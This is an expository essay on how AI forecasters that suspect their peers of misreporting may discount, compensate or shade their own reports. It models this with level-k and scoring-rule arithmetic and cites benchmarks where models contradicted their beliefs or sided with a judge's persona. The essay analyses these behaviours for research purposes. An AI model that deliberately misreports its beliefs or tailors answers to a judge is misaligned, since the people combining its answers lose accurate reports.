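# How expecting other AI agents to misreport changes an honest agent's own reports

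## Honest reports, suspected peers and levels of reasoning

Researchers and developers now often ask several AI systems the same question and combine the answers, because a group of imperfect forecasters tends to do better than its average member. The method relies on each system reporting what it believes. A system can instead shade its report by stating something other than its belief to influence a result or a reward (economists call this strategic misreporting). Shading damages the combined answer directly. The expectation of shading may also damage it, because an honest system that expects the others to shade may change its own answer even if none of them do.

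Suppose five AI forecasters each give a probability that a bill will pass this year, and a program averages the five numbers. One forecaster believes the probability is 60%. Its operator has told it that the other four may exaggerate upwards, although all four report what they believe. The forecaster can still answer 60%. It can also answer 40% to bring the average closer to the figure it thinks is right. If it sees the other answers first, it can trust them less and end up with a different belief. Or it may fear that a high number will make it look like it is exaggerating too, and report a lower one. Any of the last three responses can change the average, even though the other four forecasters reported honestly.

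The anticipation effect is the change in an honest agent's output caused by its belief that other agents shade their reports, while those reports stay the same. If the peers' reports also changed, the agent's answer might change for that reason alone. A clean measurement would run the same agent twice on the same question with the same peer reports and alter only what it expects of the peers. No published study appears to have done this for the whole chain from suspicion to a changed group answer, so each piece of evidence covers only part of it.

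### Three ways of combining answers

The simplest way to combine agents' reports is to average them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, put 254 yes-or-no questions from the play-money forecasting site Manifold Markets to 15 language models and compared ways of merging their probabilities. Weights learned from past questions did better than the mean, the median and every single model. Each model reported before seeing any other's forecast, and the standard prompt did not mention other forecasters, so the models had no cue to adjust for what others might report. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that draws 10 independent forecasts per question, since the gains flatten out after a handful. Averaging helps because forecasters make partly independent errors, which cancel. But if several honest models lower their probabilities because they all expect others to exaggerate, their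 errors point the same way and no longer cancel.

In a prediction market, agents trade a security that pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and the price serves as the group's probability of yes. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave each of three AI traders private information and let them trade in turn with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. A trader who sees the price rise can infer that somebody holds information favouring yes, but this inference is weaker if the trader suspects a bluff. Galanis also let some of the agents post public messages and keep private notes, and found that in 99% of markets the messages were on average much shorter than the notes and different in content. Galanis interprets this as agents hoarding information, but a short message may just be a summary. The finding also covers only what agents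 disclose, not what their peers suspect.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, tries to work out which of them is defending the correct one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. Debaters may be assigned a side, so their arguments don't reliably show what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) therefore recorded what models believed before they debated a set of subjective questions. Given the choice, the models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had held beforehand,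 though they were more persuasive when they argued for their own. This suggests that debaters adapt to what they know about the judge, but the experiments don't show whether they also adapt to what they suspect about their opponent.

### What "honest" can mean

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes truthful systems, whose statements match the world, from honest systems, whose statements match their own beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer more precisely as the value the agent considers most probable. An agent can always meet this standard, however little it knows, but it cannot guarantee that its answer is true.

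Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the distinction into a test. They asked 30 models neutral questions to establish what each believed, then asked about the same facts in situations that gave the model a reason to say something else. The ten models in their main ranking, all from early 2025 or before, contradicted their own beliefs in 27% to 63% of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. The tests involved no suspected peers, and the pressure came from the task, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The benchmark shows that one can measure a language model's beliefs separately from its reports, which any test of anticipation requires.

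The word "honest" can fairly describe either a truth-telling agent, which always reports its belief, or an accuracy-seeking agent, which wants the group's final answer to be right and may depart from its own belief to get it there. Their reports can differ even when no agent suspects another of misreporting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studied voters who all want the better of two options to win, and found that it is not rational for all of them to vote sincerely, that is, as their own information suggests. This is because a vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and the circumstances in which it does so carry information about what the others know.

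For example, three jurors each receive a private signal that is right 80% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and the group adopts "yes" only if all three vote for it. A juror with a "no" signal gives "yes" a 20% chance of being correct. But this juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other two vote yes. If they vote according to their signals, there are then two "yes" signals and one "no" signal, which raises the chance to 80%, so an accuracy-seeking juror votes yes. If the juror instead suspects that the other two vote yes whatever they have seen, their votes carry no information, the chance stays at 20%, and the accuracy-seeking juror votes no. A truth-telling juror with a "no" signal, who votes before hearing from anyone, votes no in both cases.

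The choice of definition therefore matters in practice for developers. Training a model to state its beliefs rules out the juror's manoeuvre, while training it to make the group's answer correct encourages it. The manoeuvre is also not clearly a lie. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating what one does not believe with the intent that the listener believe it, and a forecaster who answers 40% to bring an average to 60% does not intend anyone to believe 40%. However, their scoring only compares statement with belief, so it would count the forecaster's answer as a lie.

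### Four routes from suspicion to a changed answer

Discounting means giving a peer's report less weight, or subtracting an expected bias from it, before forming one's own belief. Of the four routes, only discounting leaves the agent's report equal to its belief, because it changes the belief.

The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer to a question is yes, then hears "yes" from a peer whose signal is right 80% of the time. If the agent is sure the peer is honest, its belief in yes should rise to 80%. Now suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the peer always says "yes". The chance of hearing "yes" is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the true answer is yes, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is no. The agent's belief in yes should therefore be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If *q* is the chance the agent gives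 to the peer always saying "yes", its belief after hearing "yes" should be (0.8 + 0.2*q*) / (1 + *q*). A 10% suspicion lowers that belief from 80% to about 75%.

The agent does not discount a "no" from the same peer, since only an honest peer would say it, and lowers its estimate to 20%. If the peer is in fact honest, this asymmetry biases the agent's answers downward. Over many such questions the peer says "yes" half the time, so the agent's answers of 60% and 20% average 40%, although the true answer is yes in 50% of cases. The agent reports every belief faithfully, but its reports are too low on average because it has corrected for an upward bias the peer didn't have. If half of all such peers really were yes-sayers, "yes" would come up 75% of the time and the agent's answers would average 50%, as they should, so the discounting itself is sound and the bias comes entirely from the false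 suspicion.

Compensation is misreporting in the opposite direction to cancel the shading one expects from others. An accuracy-seeking agent may do this, but a truth-telling agent cannot. Sports judging is a useful test because judges on an international panel can guess whom the others will favour. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski examined ski-jumping scores from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons and confirmed that judges mark their compatriots up. If the other judges compensated, they would mark down jumpers who have a compatriot on the panel. Krumer and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind, although earlier work on Olympic ski jumping had found such compensation. It seems that people do not reliably compensate for bias, even when the motive for it is obvious.

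In reputational shading, an honest agent changes its report to avoid being taken for a dishonest one. A forecaster that believes 90% might say 75% because the operator is looking for exaggerators. The shading depends more on how suspicious the audience is, or how suspicious the agent thinks the audience is, than on the agent's own view of its peers. The remaining route is imitation, where an agent decides it may misreport because others do. That agent is no longer honest in either sense, but imitation is still part of the anticipation effect as long as the agent's belief about others caused it to misreport.

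Compensation, reputational shading and imitation all make an agent's report differ from its belief, but not necessarily in the same direction. When agents expect exaggeration, a compensating agent reports below its belief and an imitating agent reports above it, so a group containing both could show no average change even though every member misreports. Sealed reports partly separate these causes from the discounting of peers' answers, because an agent that has not seen those answers cannot discount them. Any effect that remains must come from the causes that make reports differ from beliefs. The temptation to misreport also depends on how agents are paid, since a proper scoring rule (one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score) removes part of the motive.

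### Levels of reasoning

All these routes start from a belief about the other agents, so a theory of the effect has to explain where such beliefs come from. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. An honest agent that expects honest peers to shade their reports holds a false belief, so an analysis limited to equilibrium excludes this case.

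The main alternatives grew out of a guessing game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, seated 15 to 18 people in a classroom and asked each to write down a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to a given fraction of the group's average. In four of the sessions, that fraction was two thirds. Nobody then has reason to choose more than 67, since two thirds of the average cannot exceed that. If everyone sees this, nobody has reason to choose more than 44, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. In the first round of these four sessions, no player chose zero and the average was 36.73. Two thirds of that is about 24, so a player who had reasoned all the way to equilibrium and chosen zero would have been far from the target.

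Nagel explained the choices by counting steps. A player who does not reason about the others picks 50 on average. A player who expects this of everyone else picks two thirds of 50, and a player who expects *that* of everyone else takes two thirds again. With *p* for the fraction, the choice at level *k* is

*a*ₖ = *p* × *a*ₖ₋₁ = 50*p*ᵏ,

which gives 50, 33, 22, 15 and so on. Almost half the first-round choices in the sessions with fractions of one half and two thirds lay near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth lay at level 3 or beyond.

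In a level-k model of any game, a level-k player assumes that all others reason exactly one level less deeply and responds as well as it can to that. Every higher level therefore depends on the level-0 anchor, the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason about others. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, tested a related theory on games with three options per player. They sorted people into five types by their picture of the other players, and their data led them to reject a further type whose expectations were correct. According to Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, theirs was the first version in which a player responds to a mixture of lower-level and equilibrium players.

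Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave the mixture its usual form. In their cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes the others are a mixture of all lower levels, in the right proportions relative to one another, and overlooks anyone who reasons as deeply as itself or more so. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of level-*h* players, a level-*k* player believes the share to be

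*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], for *h* below *k*.

The share of players at each level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!, whose only parameter, τ, is the average level. Camerer and colleagues estimated a median τ of 1.61 across 24 sets of guessing-game data and suggested 1.5 as a working value for other games. Kader and Lee (2025) calculate in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that at τ = 1.5, a level-2 player assumes 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the two-thirds game, that player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7.

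| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The two models can differ much more than this when forecasters suspect each other. In the earlier example of the peer who says "yes", suppose that a level-0 agent always says "yes" and that a level-1 agent, which can learn nothing from such peers, reports its own signal. In both models, a level-1 listener ignores the peer and stays at 50%. A level-2 listener in the level-k model assumes that every peer is at level 1, so it trusts the "yes" completely and moves to 80%. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 listener still allows a 40% chance that the peer always says "yes", and the discount formula gives 63%.

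Such results depend mostly on the anchor, which is the assumed behaviour of level-0 players. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, stress that these players need not exist. Level 0 is what a level-1 player imagines the others to be, and researchers who estimate how many real players fit the description usually find few or none. Similarly, an agent can respond to shading that no peer commits. Most applications assume that level-0 players choose at random, but for messages Crawford and colleagues favour an anchor based on literal meaning, in which the sender tells the truth and the listener believes it. An analyst who starts from truthful senders will predict a different amount of suspicion at every higher level than one who starts from habitual exaggerators.

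That freedom is also the main criticism of these models. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) show that a level-k model with unrestricted shares can fit any observed frequency of choices in a simple two-option game, so no result could count against it. They also ran experiments that asked people what they believed about the other players. The level-k model's predictions about choices failed in most of the games, and its predictions about beliefs failed in all of them. Crawford and colleagues are more favourable. They find that level-k models often predict first responses to an unfamiliar game better than equilibrium does, with most people at levels 1 and 2. Both findings can hold, because a model may rank choices usefully while getting the underlying beliefs wrong. But the anticipation effect depends on beliefs, so an experimenter should ask agents directly what they expect of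 their peers, and should fix the anchor and the shares before looking at the answers.

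## A level-k model of an averaged ensemble

Given an anchor, a short calculation shows how far an honest agent would move its report if it reasoned in levels. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, although its simplest case matches formulas in two papers on averaged reports. It doesn't provide evidence that honest agents reason this way.

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of voters who will turn out at an election. Each agent has a private estimate that is right on average, and the agents share no other information. They send sealed reports to a program, which takes the mean. Write *d* for the amount by which an agent's report departs from its own estimate, and *D* for the average departure it expects from the other *n* − 1 agents. Errors of estimation average out to zero, so the agent expects the group's answer to be off by

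[*d* + (*n* − 1)*D*] / *n*.

The agent wants the group to be right but also dislikes misreporting. Its penalty is the group's squared error plus *c* times its own squared departure:

penalty = ([*d* + (*n* − 1)*D*] / *n*)² + *cd*² + a constant.

The constant comes from the noise in everyone's estimates, which the agent cannot change. Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives the best reply:

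*d* = −(*n* − 1)*D* / (1 + *cn*²).

The minus sign means the agent compensates. The weight *c* could reflect training for honesty or the risk of a spot check. At *c* = 0 the agent cares only about accuracy, and as *c* grows its report approaches the truthful one. The agent must also know that a program will average its number with others.

With *c* = 0 the formula reduces to *d* = −(*n* − 1)*D*, a reply economists have derived before. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, studied senders who each hold one piece of information and have a publicly known bias, while a centre averages their reports. A sender's best report departs from its information by *n* times its own bias, minus the total departure it expects from everyone else. An unbiased sender departs only by this second term, which Rausser and colleagues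 call counter-exaggeration. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, derive the same reply for weighted averages. Both papers analyse only equilibria, so neither covers an honest agent with a false suspicion.

### Five forecasters and a ten-point suspicion

Suppose five agents all have estimates of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the anchor overstates its estimate by 10 points. With *c* = 0, a level-1 agent expects its four peers to report 60, so it must report 10, 40 points below its estimate, to bring the mean back to 50. A level-2 agent expects its peers to report 10 and would need to report 210, so it reports the maximum of 100. A level-3 agent expects four reports of 100 and reports 0. Deeper levels continue to alternate between 100 and 0.

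Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that, on any bounded scale of whole numbers, such a chain must end in a fixed point or a cycle. When it cycles, an observer cannot infer an agent's level from its report. Here, a report of 100 could come from level 2, level 4 or any higher even level.

If agents have a modest dislike of misreporting (*c* = 0.2), the denominator is 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 6, so an agent at each level shifts its report by two thirds of the shift it expects from the others, in the opposite direction.

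| Level | Report with *c* = 0 | Departure with *c* = 0.2, level-k | Same, cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 | Same, cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 | 10 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 100 | +4.4 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the level-k model, the departures shrink from one level to the next only if *n* − 1 is smaller than 1 + *cn*², that is, if *c* exceeds (*n* − 2)/*n*². This threshold is 0.12 for five agents and is highest for four, at 0.125, so the departures die out in a group of any size if *c* is above 0.125. Below the threshold, agents at each level overcorrect for the level before, and the departures grow. With five agents and *c* = 0.05, they run +10, −17.8, +31.6. Deeper reasoning therefore brings agents' reports closer to the truth if they dislike misreporting enough, and otherwise moves them further from it.

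The cognitive hierarchy model starts from the same anchor but gives different answers. When the average level is 1.5, a level-2 agent expects a departure of +10 with weight 0.4 and −6.7 with weight 0.6. These cancel, so it reports its estimate. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium strategy here, and Camerer and colleagues prove that once one level plays an equilibrium strategy, all higher levels do too, so they also report their estimates. The exact cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers. With an average level of 1, the level-2 agent gives the two departures equal weight, expects +1.7 and departs by −1.1. With an average level of 2, it expects −1.1 and departs by +0.7. The direction of its departure therefore depends on the average level, which the analyst has to estimate or assume.

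Camerer and colleagues criticize the level-k model because they find its alternation between levels implausible. In a game where firms decide whether to enter a market, even levels enter when demand is low and stay out when it is high, while odd levels do the reverse. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) provides some direct evidence on what people expect of each other. One set of participants played games, and another set predicted how they had played. The predictors often expected a handful of players to follow a naive strategy and others to respond as well as possible to it. These expectations are closer to a mixture of levels than to a single level, but the study concerns people playing games, and AI forecasters may picture their peers differently.

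### The damage when the peers are honest

If four peers shade up by 10 and the fifth agent reports truthfully, the mean is 8 points too high. A single compensator with *c* = 0 removes that error by reporting 40 points low. If the peers are honest, the same report makes the mean 8 points too low. An agent that thinks the two cases are equally likely expects an average departure of 5 and reports 20 points low, which leaves the mean off by 4 points either way. The squared error is then 16, compared with an average of 32 if it reports truthfully. Acting on a moderate suspicion is reasonable for an accuracy-seeking agent, provided no other agent does the same.

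If all five honest agents compensate, each reports 40 points low and the mean falls by 40. Compensation can also do harm when the suspicion is mostly right. Suppose three agents report 10 points too high, and the two honest agents each believe that all four of their peers do so. Each honest agent then reports 40 points low, which makes the mean 10 points too low, since (30 − 80)/5 = −10. If both had reported truthfully, it would have been only 6 points too high. The harm is smaller if agents dislike misreporting. With *c* = 0.2, one compensator among honest peers lowers the mean by 1.3 points, and five lower it by 6.7.

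Those figures assume that all the compensators reason at level 1. If instead the five honest agents are spread over levels 1 and up in the Poisson proportions for an average level of 1.5, again with *c* = 0.2, the mean is about 1.8 points low on average in the level-k model and 2.9 points low in the cognitive hierarchy model. The group does worse in the cognitive hierarchy model even though its members misreport less, because no level-2 agents report too high to offset the level-1 agents' low reports.

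The overshoot arises because the agents all correct at once. Li and colleagues show that players who revise one at a time, each seeing the latest reports, reach an equilibrium without needing to know what the others want. Suppose five agents with estimates of 50 have all reported 60 and then take turns to revise, with *c* = 0. The first drops to 10, which brings the mean to 50, so the other four have no reason to change their reports. Agents can't correct in this way when reports are sealed, because they don't see what the others have reported.

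Open reports create a different problem, because an agent that can read its peers' answers can discount them. Suppose an agent reads four honest reports, subtracts 10 from each and averages the results with its own estimate. This removes 40 points from a total that it divides by five, so its belief ends up 8 points too low. Because the agent then reports that belief faithfully, a test that compares its statements with its beliefs, as the MASK benchmark does, would not detect the error.

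If all five agents discount in this way and the program averages their revised beliefs, the group's answer is still only 8 points low, compared with 40 for five compensators. The compensators' error is larger because each one tries to cancel the whole group's supposed shading by itself, whereas a discounter corrects only its own reading of the evidence. In this model, false suspicion causes five times as much error in a group of pure accuracy-seekers as in a group of truth-tellers.

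### Why everything depends on the anchor

None of these distortions would occur if the anchor were truthful. A level-1 agent would expect *D* = 0 and report its estimate, so a level-2 agent would do the same, as would agents at every higher level. This holds in both models and for every value of *c*.

Equilibrium analysis gives the same result. Suppose all the agents are honest and know it, and let *S* be the sum of their actual departures. Each agent's best reply satisfies *cn*²*d* = −*S*. Since *S* is the same for everyone, all the agents depart by the same amount. If that amount were positive, *S* would be positive and the equation would make *d* negative, a contradiction. The same argument rules out a negative amount. So if the agents dislike misreporting at all (*c* > 0), the only equilibrium is for everyone to tell the truth. At *c* = 0, the departures only have to sum to zero, so one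 agent could report 20 points high and another 20 points low. Li and colleagues likewise find infinitely many equilibria when players share a target that the mean can reach, and in all of them the mean hits it.

The anticipation effect in this model therefore comes entirely from the 10 points that the analyst put into the anchor. With the usual random anchor, which Camerer and colleagues call a placeholder, level-0 reports on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50 whatever the truth is. An agent whose estimate is 50 has no reason to depart from it. An agent whose estimate is 80 expects its peers' reports to average 30 points too low, and with *c* = 0.2 it adds 20 points and reports 100. An agent whose estimate is 20 reports 0. A random anchor thus leads honest agents to exaggerate away from the middle of the scale, even though they don't suspect anyone of favouring either side.

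An agent could come to believe that its peers shade upwards from an operator's warning, experience with other agents, or training text, since people often write about manipulated averages. Rausser and colleagues cite LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that averaged banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs and whose manipulation led to huge settlements. They also quote a reputation-management company's advice that the only realistic answer to false reviews is an overwhelming majority of positive ones. A language model trained on such material might suspect a group of honest forecasters of shading their reports, although the algebra cannot show whether any does.

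### Mean and median

If all five estimates are 50 and one agent reports 10, the mean is 42 and the median is still 50. The median also weakens the motive to compensate. An agent that expects four reports of 60 also expects the median to be 60 whatever it reports, so even the slightest dislike of misreporting is enough to keep it truthful.

Real estimates differ, so an agent can still pull the median as far as the next report. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, one very low report alongside four honest ones lowers the median by about 3 points on average, compared with the 8 points by which a compensator moves the mean. But the median fails once a majority shifts its reports in the same direction. With three reports of 10 and two of 50, the median is 10 and the mean is 26. The median is also less accurate when everyone is honest, with a typical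 error of 5.4 points compared with 4.5 for the mean.

A common compromise is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging. LIBOR used one, and skating competitions use one too. In the five-agent example, the trimmed mean discards a single report of 10 and gives 50. With two such reports, it discards only one and falls to about 37.

The theoretical case for the median is that truthful reporting is always a best strategy if each player has a fixed target and wants the result as close to it as possible. Accuracy-seeking agents do not meet this condition, because the answer they want depends on what the others know. Li and colleagues describe the mean as the textbook example of a rule under which truthful reporting is not always a best strategy, even with fixed targets. They add that people often choose the mean anyway because it gives better estimates and is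 easier to explain.

*Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation. It builds on a result from Grüner and Kiel's *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, that under the median rule an agent reports the answer it would want if its own information were the median. For example, suppose the right answer is the average of five independent numbers between 0 and 100, all values being equally likely, and each agent sees one of them. An agent that sees 75 expects the other four to average 50, so its honest forecast is 55. But its report sets the group's answer only if two agents hold lower numbers, which average 37.5, and two hold higher ones, which average 87.5. The right answer is then 65 on average, so the agent reports 65. This is 10 points above its honest forecast, even though it suspects no one of misreporting. The same logic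 led the juror in the earlier example to vote against its own signal.

*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) shows that the mean beats the median for any number of agents when information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the set of allowed reports optimally. That comparison concerns strategic agents with differing interests, and it does not test how well either rule works when agents are falsely suspicious. If a developer is worried about one or two suspicious agents in an otherwise honest ensemble, the arithmetic favours the median. The median does not help if every agent has received the same warning and acted on it.

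### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model assumes that an agent knows which way its peers shade their reports. If the agent thinks each peer is equally likely to add 10 points or subtract 10, then *D* = 0 and it reports truthfully, however dishonest it believes the others to be. Rausser and colleagues similarly find that, in games where the players' biases are symmetric around zero, the middle player, who has no bias, reports truthfully.

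An agent that reads its peers' reports gives them less weight if it suspects misreporting, even if it doesn't know the direction. Suppose every estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points and the agent believes that each of its four peers independently shades its report up or down by 10 points. The best fixed weights then count each peer half as much as the agent's own estimate. If the peers are honest, the agent's answer has no bias, and its variance rises only from 20 to 22. If the agent believes instead that all four shade in the same unknown direction, it puts 56% of the weight on its own estimate and the variance rises to 36. The agent has then discarded good information, but its answer is no more likely to be too low than too high.

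The minus sign in the formula also depends on agents wanting the right answer. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) reports the evidence of compensation in Olympic ski jumping mentioned earlier. It also reports that in figure skating, the other judges gave a skater higher scores when the panel included one of the skater's compatriots, which fits vote trading better than compensation. Agents that trade favours, or that imitate the shading they expect, would shift their reports in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

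The formula for sealed reports still holds when the estimates are not equally precise, because an agent that has seen only its own estimate expects the others' estimates to centre on it, however accurate they are. Precision does affect the error of an agent that reads its peers' reports and wrongly discounts them. That error is 10 points times the total weight the agent gives those reports, so a false suspicion causes the largest error in the agent with the least precise estimate. The error is 8 points when all five estimates are equally precise, 5 if the agent trusts its own estimate as much as the other four together, and almost 10 if its own estimate is nearly worthless.

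With unequal precision, a simple mean is also no longer the best way to combine the estimates, and a developer may prefer weights. For an agent with weight *w* in an average whose weights sum to 1, the best reply becomes

*d* = −*w*(1 − *w*)*D* / (*w*² + *c*).

At *c* = 0 and with a ten-point suspicion, an agent with half the weight reports 10 points low, while an agent with a twentieth of the weight wants to report 190 points low. Li and colleagues express this as an exaggeration factor of 1/*w*, so the players with the least influence exaggerate the most. If the suspicion is false, the light agent also does more harm, moving the group's answer by 9.5 points compared with 5 for the heavy one. At *c* = 0.2, the heavy agent does more harm, moving the answer by 2.8 points compared with 0.1 for the light one, because the penalty for a large departure now outweighs the light agent's gain in accuracy.

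The formula ignores the fact that percentages must lie between 0 and 100. For an agent with an estimate of 20 and *c* = 0, it gives a report of −20, but the agent can go no lower than 0 and so moves the mean by 4 points instead of 8. The limits reduce the damage from one agent but destroy information, since every level-1 agent with an estimate of 40 or less reports 0 and nobody can recover the estimate from that report. Li and colleagues calculate how common such reports become when each player pursues its own target. With five equally weighted players and targets spread evenly over the scale, 80% of reports are at one end of the scale or the other.

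Rausser and colleagues conclude that the limits of the scale stop the escalation between biased senders, and that without them no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. They also find that misreporting does no harm in itself when players know each other's biases, because each can allow for what the others do. The loss comes from reports that pile up at the limits. Honest agents who falsely suspect others of bias are worse off, because they correct for a bias that isn't there and can make the answer less accurate without coming near either end of the scale.

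The model also assumes that agents share no other information, which is usually false of forecasters. Suppose all five agents know that the historical average is 50, and one has private evidence that points to 70. It weights the two equally and believes 60. It expects its peers' private evidence to point to 60 on average, so it expects them to report 55 after averaging that evidence with the historical 50. It therefore has to report 80 to bring the mean to 60. An accuracy-seeking agent with *c* = 0 would then report 20 points above its own belief even though it expects every peer to be truthful.

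If the same agent suspects its peers of adding 10 points, it expects reports of 65 and sends 40. It would have sent 80 if it had trusted them, so the anticipation effect is 40 points. Comparing its report with its belief of 60 gives a difference of only 20 points, half the effect, so the right baseline is what the same agent reports when it expects honesty.

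## Payment rules that make one agent's best report depend on the others

The agents in the averaging model cared about the group's answer, which gave them a reason to correct for one another. A developer can instead reward each agent for its own report. The payment rule then determines whether an agent that suspects its peers can gain by misreporting.

Under one common arrangement it gains nothing. A proper scoring rule compares a forecaster's report with the outcome and, as noted earlier, pays an honest report best in expectation. The standard example is the quadratic or Brier score. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), it takes the form 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster that believes the probability is *p* expects a score of

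1 − *p*(1 − *y*)² − (1 − *p*)*y*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *y* = *p*. An agent that believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 70%, 0.75 if it reports 50% or 90%, and 0.70 if it reports 100%. The formula doesn't include any peer's report, so if the report is sealed and the agent wants only the highest expected score, it reports 70% whatever it thinks of the others.

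An agent may care about the group's answer as well as its own score. The quadratic score also works for quantities such as turnout, where it rewards agents for reporting the value they expect. Misreporting lowers an agent's expected score by the square of its departure from that value. This penalty corresponds to the term *cd*² in the averaging model, so a developer who scores agents individually is in effect choosing *c*. In a group of five, a level-1 agent that suspects each of the others of misreporting by ten points in the same direction departs by 40/(1 + 25*c*) points. Keeping that departure within one point requires a *c* of at least about 1.6, which means the agent's own score has to count for more than the group's error.

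### Trading against earlier reports

Prediction markets cannot use sealed reports, because each trade moves a price that everyone sees. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) proposed the market scoring rule for this setting. Any trader may replace the current probability with its own. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of its report minus the score of the report it replaced. It cannot change the score being subtracted, so it maximizes its expected payment by setting the probability to its own belief.

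That belief depends on how far the trader trusts earlier trades. Suppose an earlier trade moved the price from 50% to 80%, as an honest trader would after a "yes" signal that is right 80% of the time. If the next trader trusts that trade fully, it starts from 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Its own signal is equally accurate, so a "yes" multiplies those odds by four and a "no" divides them by four. It therefore moves the price to 94% after a "yes" or back to 50% after a "no". If it instead sees a 50% chance that the earlier trader was a manipulator who always pushes the price to 80%, the discount formula given earlier lowers its starting point to 60%. It then moves the price to 86% after a "yes" or 27% after a "no".

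If the earlier trader was honest, the two signals agree 68% of the time, and the suspicious trader leaves the price at 67% on average when it should average 80%. Under the quadratic score, this mistake also costs the suspicious trader about half the profit it would have expected by fully trusting the earlier trader. A market scoring rule therefore gives traders a reason to find out whether their suspicions are correct.

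Later traders can correct some of the error. A third trader who sees a price of 27% can still tell that the second had a "no" signal, and if they knew how suspicious the second had been, they could work out both earlier signals and correct the price. But real traders seem to find it hard to tell which trades carry information. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly shifted prices in 817 markets, and later trades had only partly undone the shifts after 60 days.

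The rule guarantees honesty only when a trader trades once. A trader that will trade again might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow and then trade back at a profit. This works only if the others trust the first trade. Galanis relies on Ostrovsky's theorem that, for a suitable class of securities, rational traders reach the right price in every Nash equilibrium, whether or not they plan ahead. But the theorem doesn't cover traders with false suspicions, because nobody holds one in an equilibrium. Galanis's own AI traders also often missed the right price in the harder markets.

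### Contests with a single prize

In many forecasting contests only the highest scorer wins a prize, so a proper scoring rule no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report truthfully, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event fails to happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 91% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it considers 80% likely. If it wrongly expects its rival to exaggerate to 97%, it will report 98%, seven points higher than if it had expected an honest report.

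Unlike in the averaging model, a truthful anchor does not remove every distortion here. If the level-0 forecasters are truthful, a level-1 forecaster who believes the probability is 80% reports 91%. Its level-2 rival must then report at least 92%, and the reports climb towards 100% with each further level.

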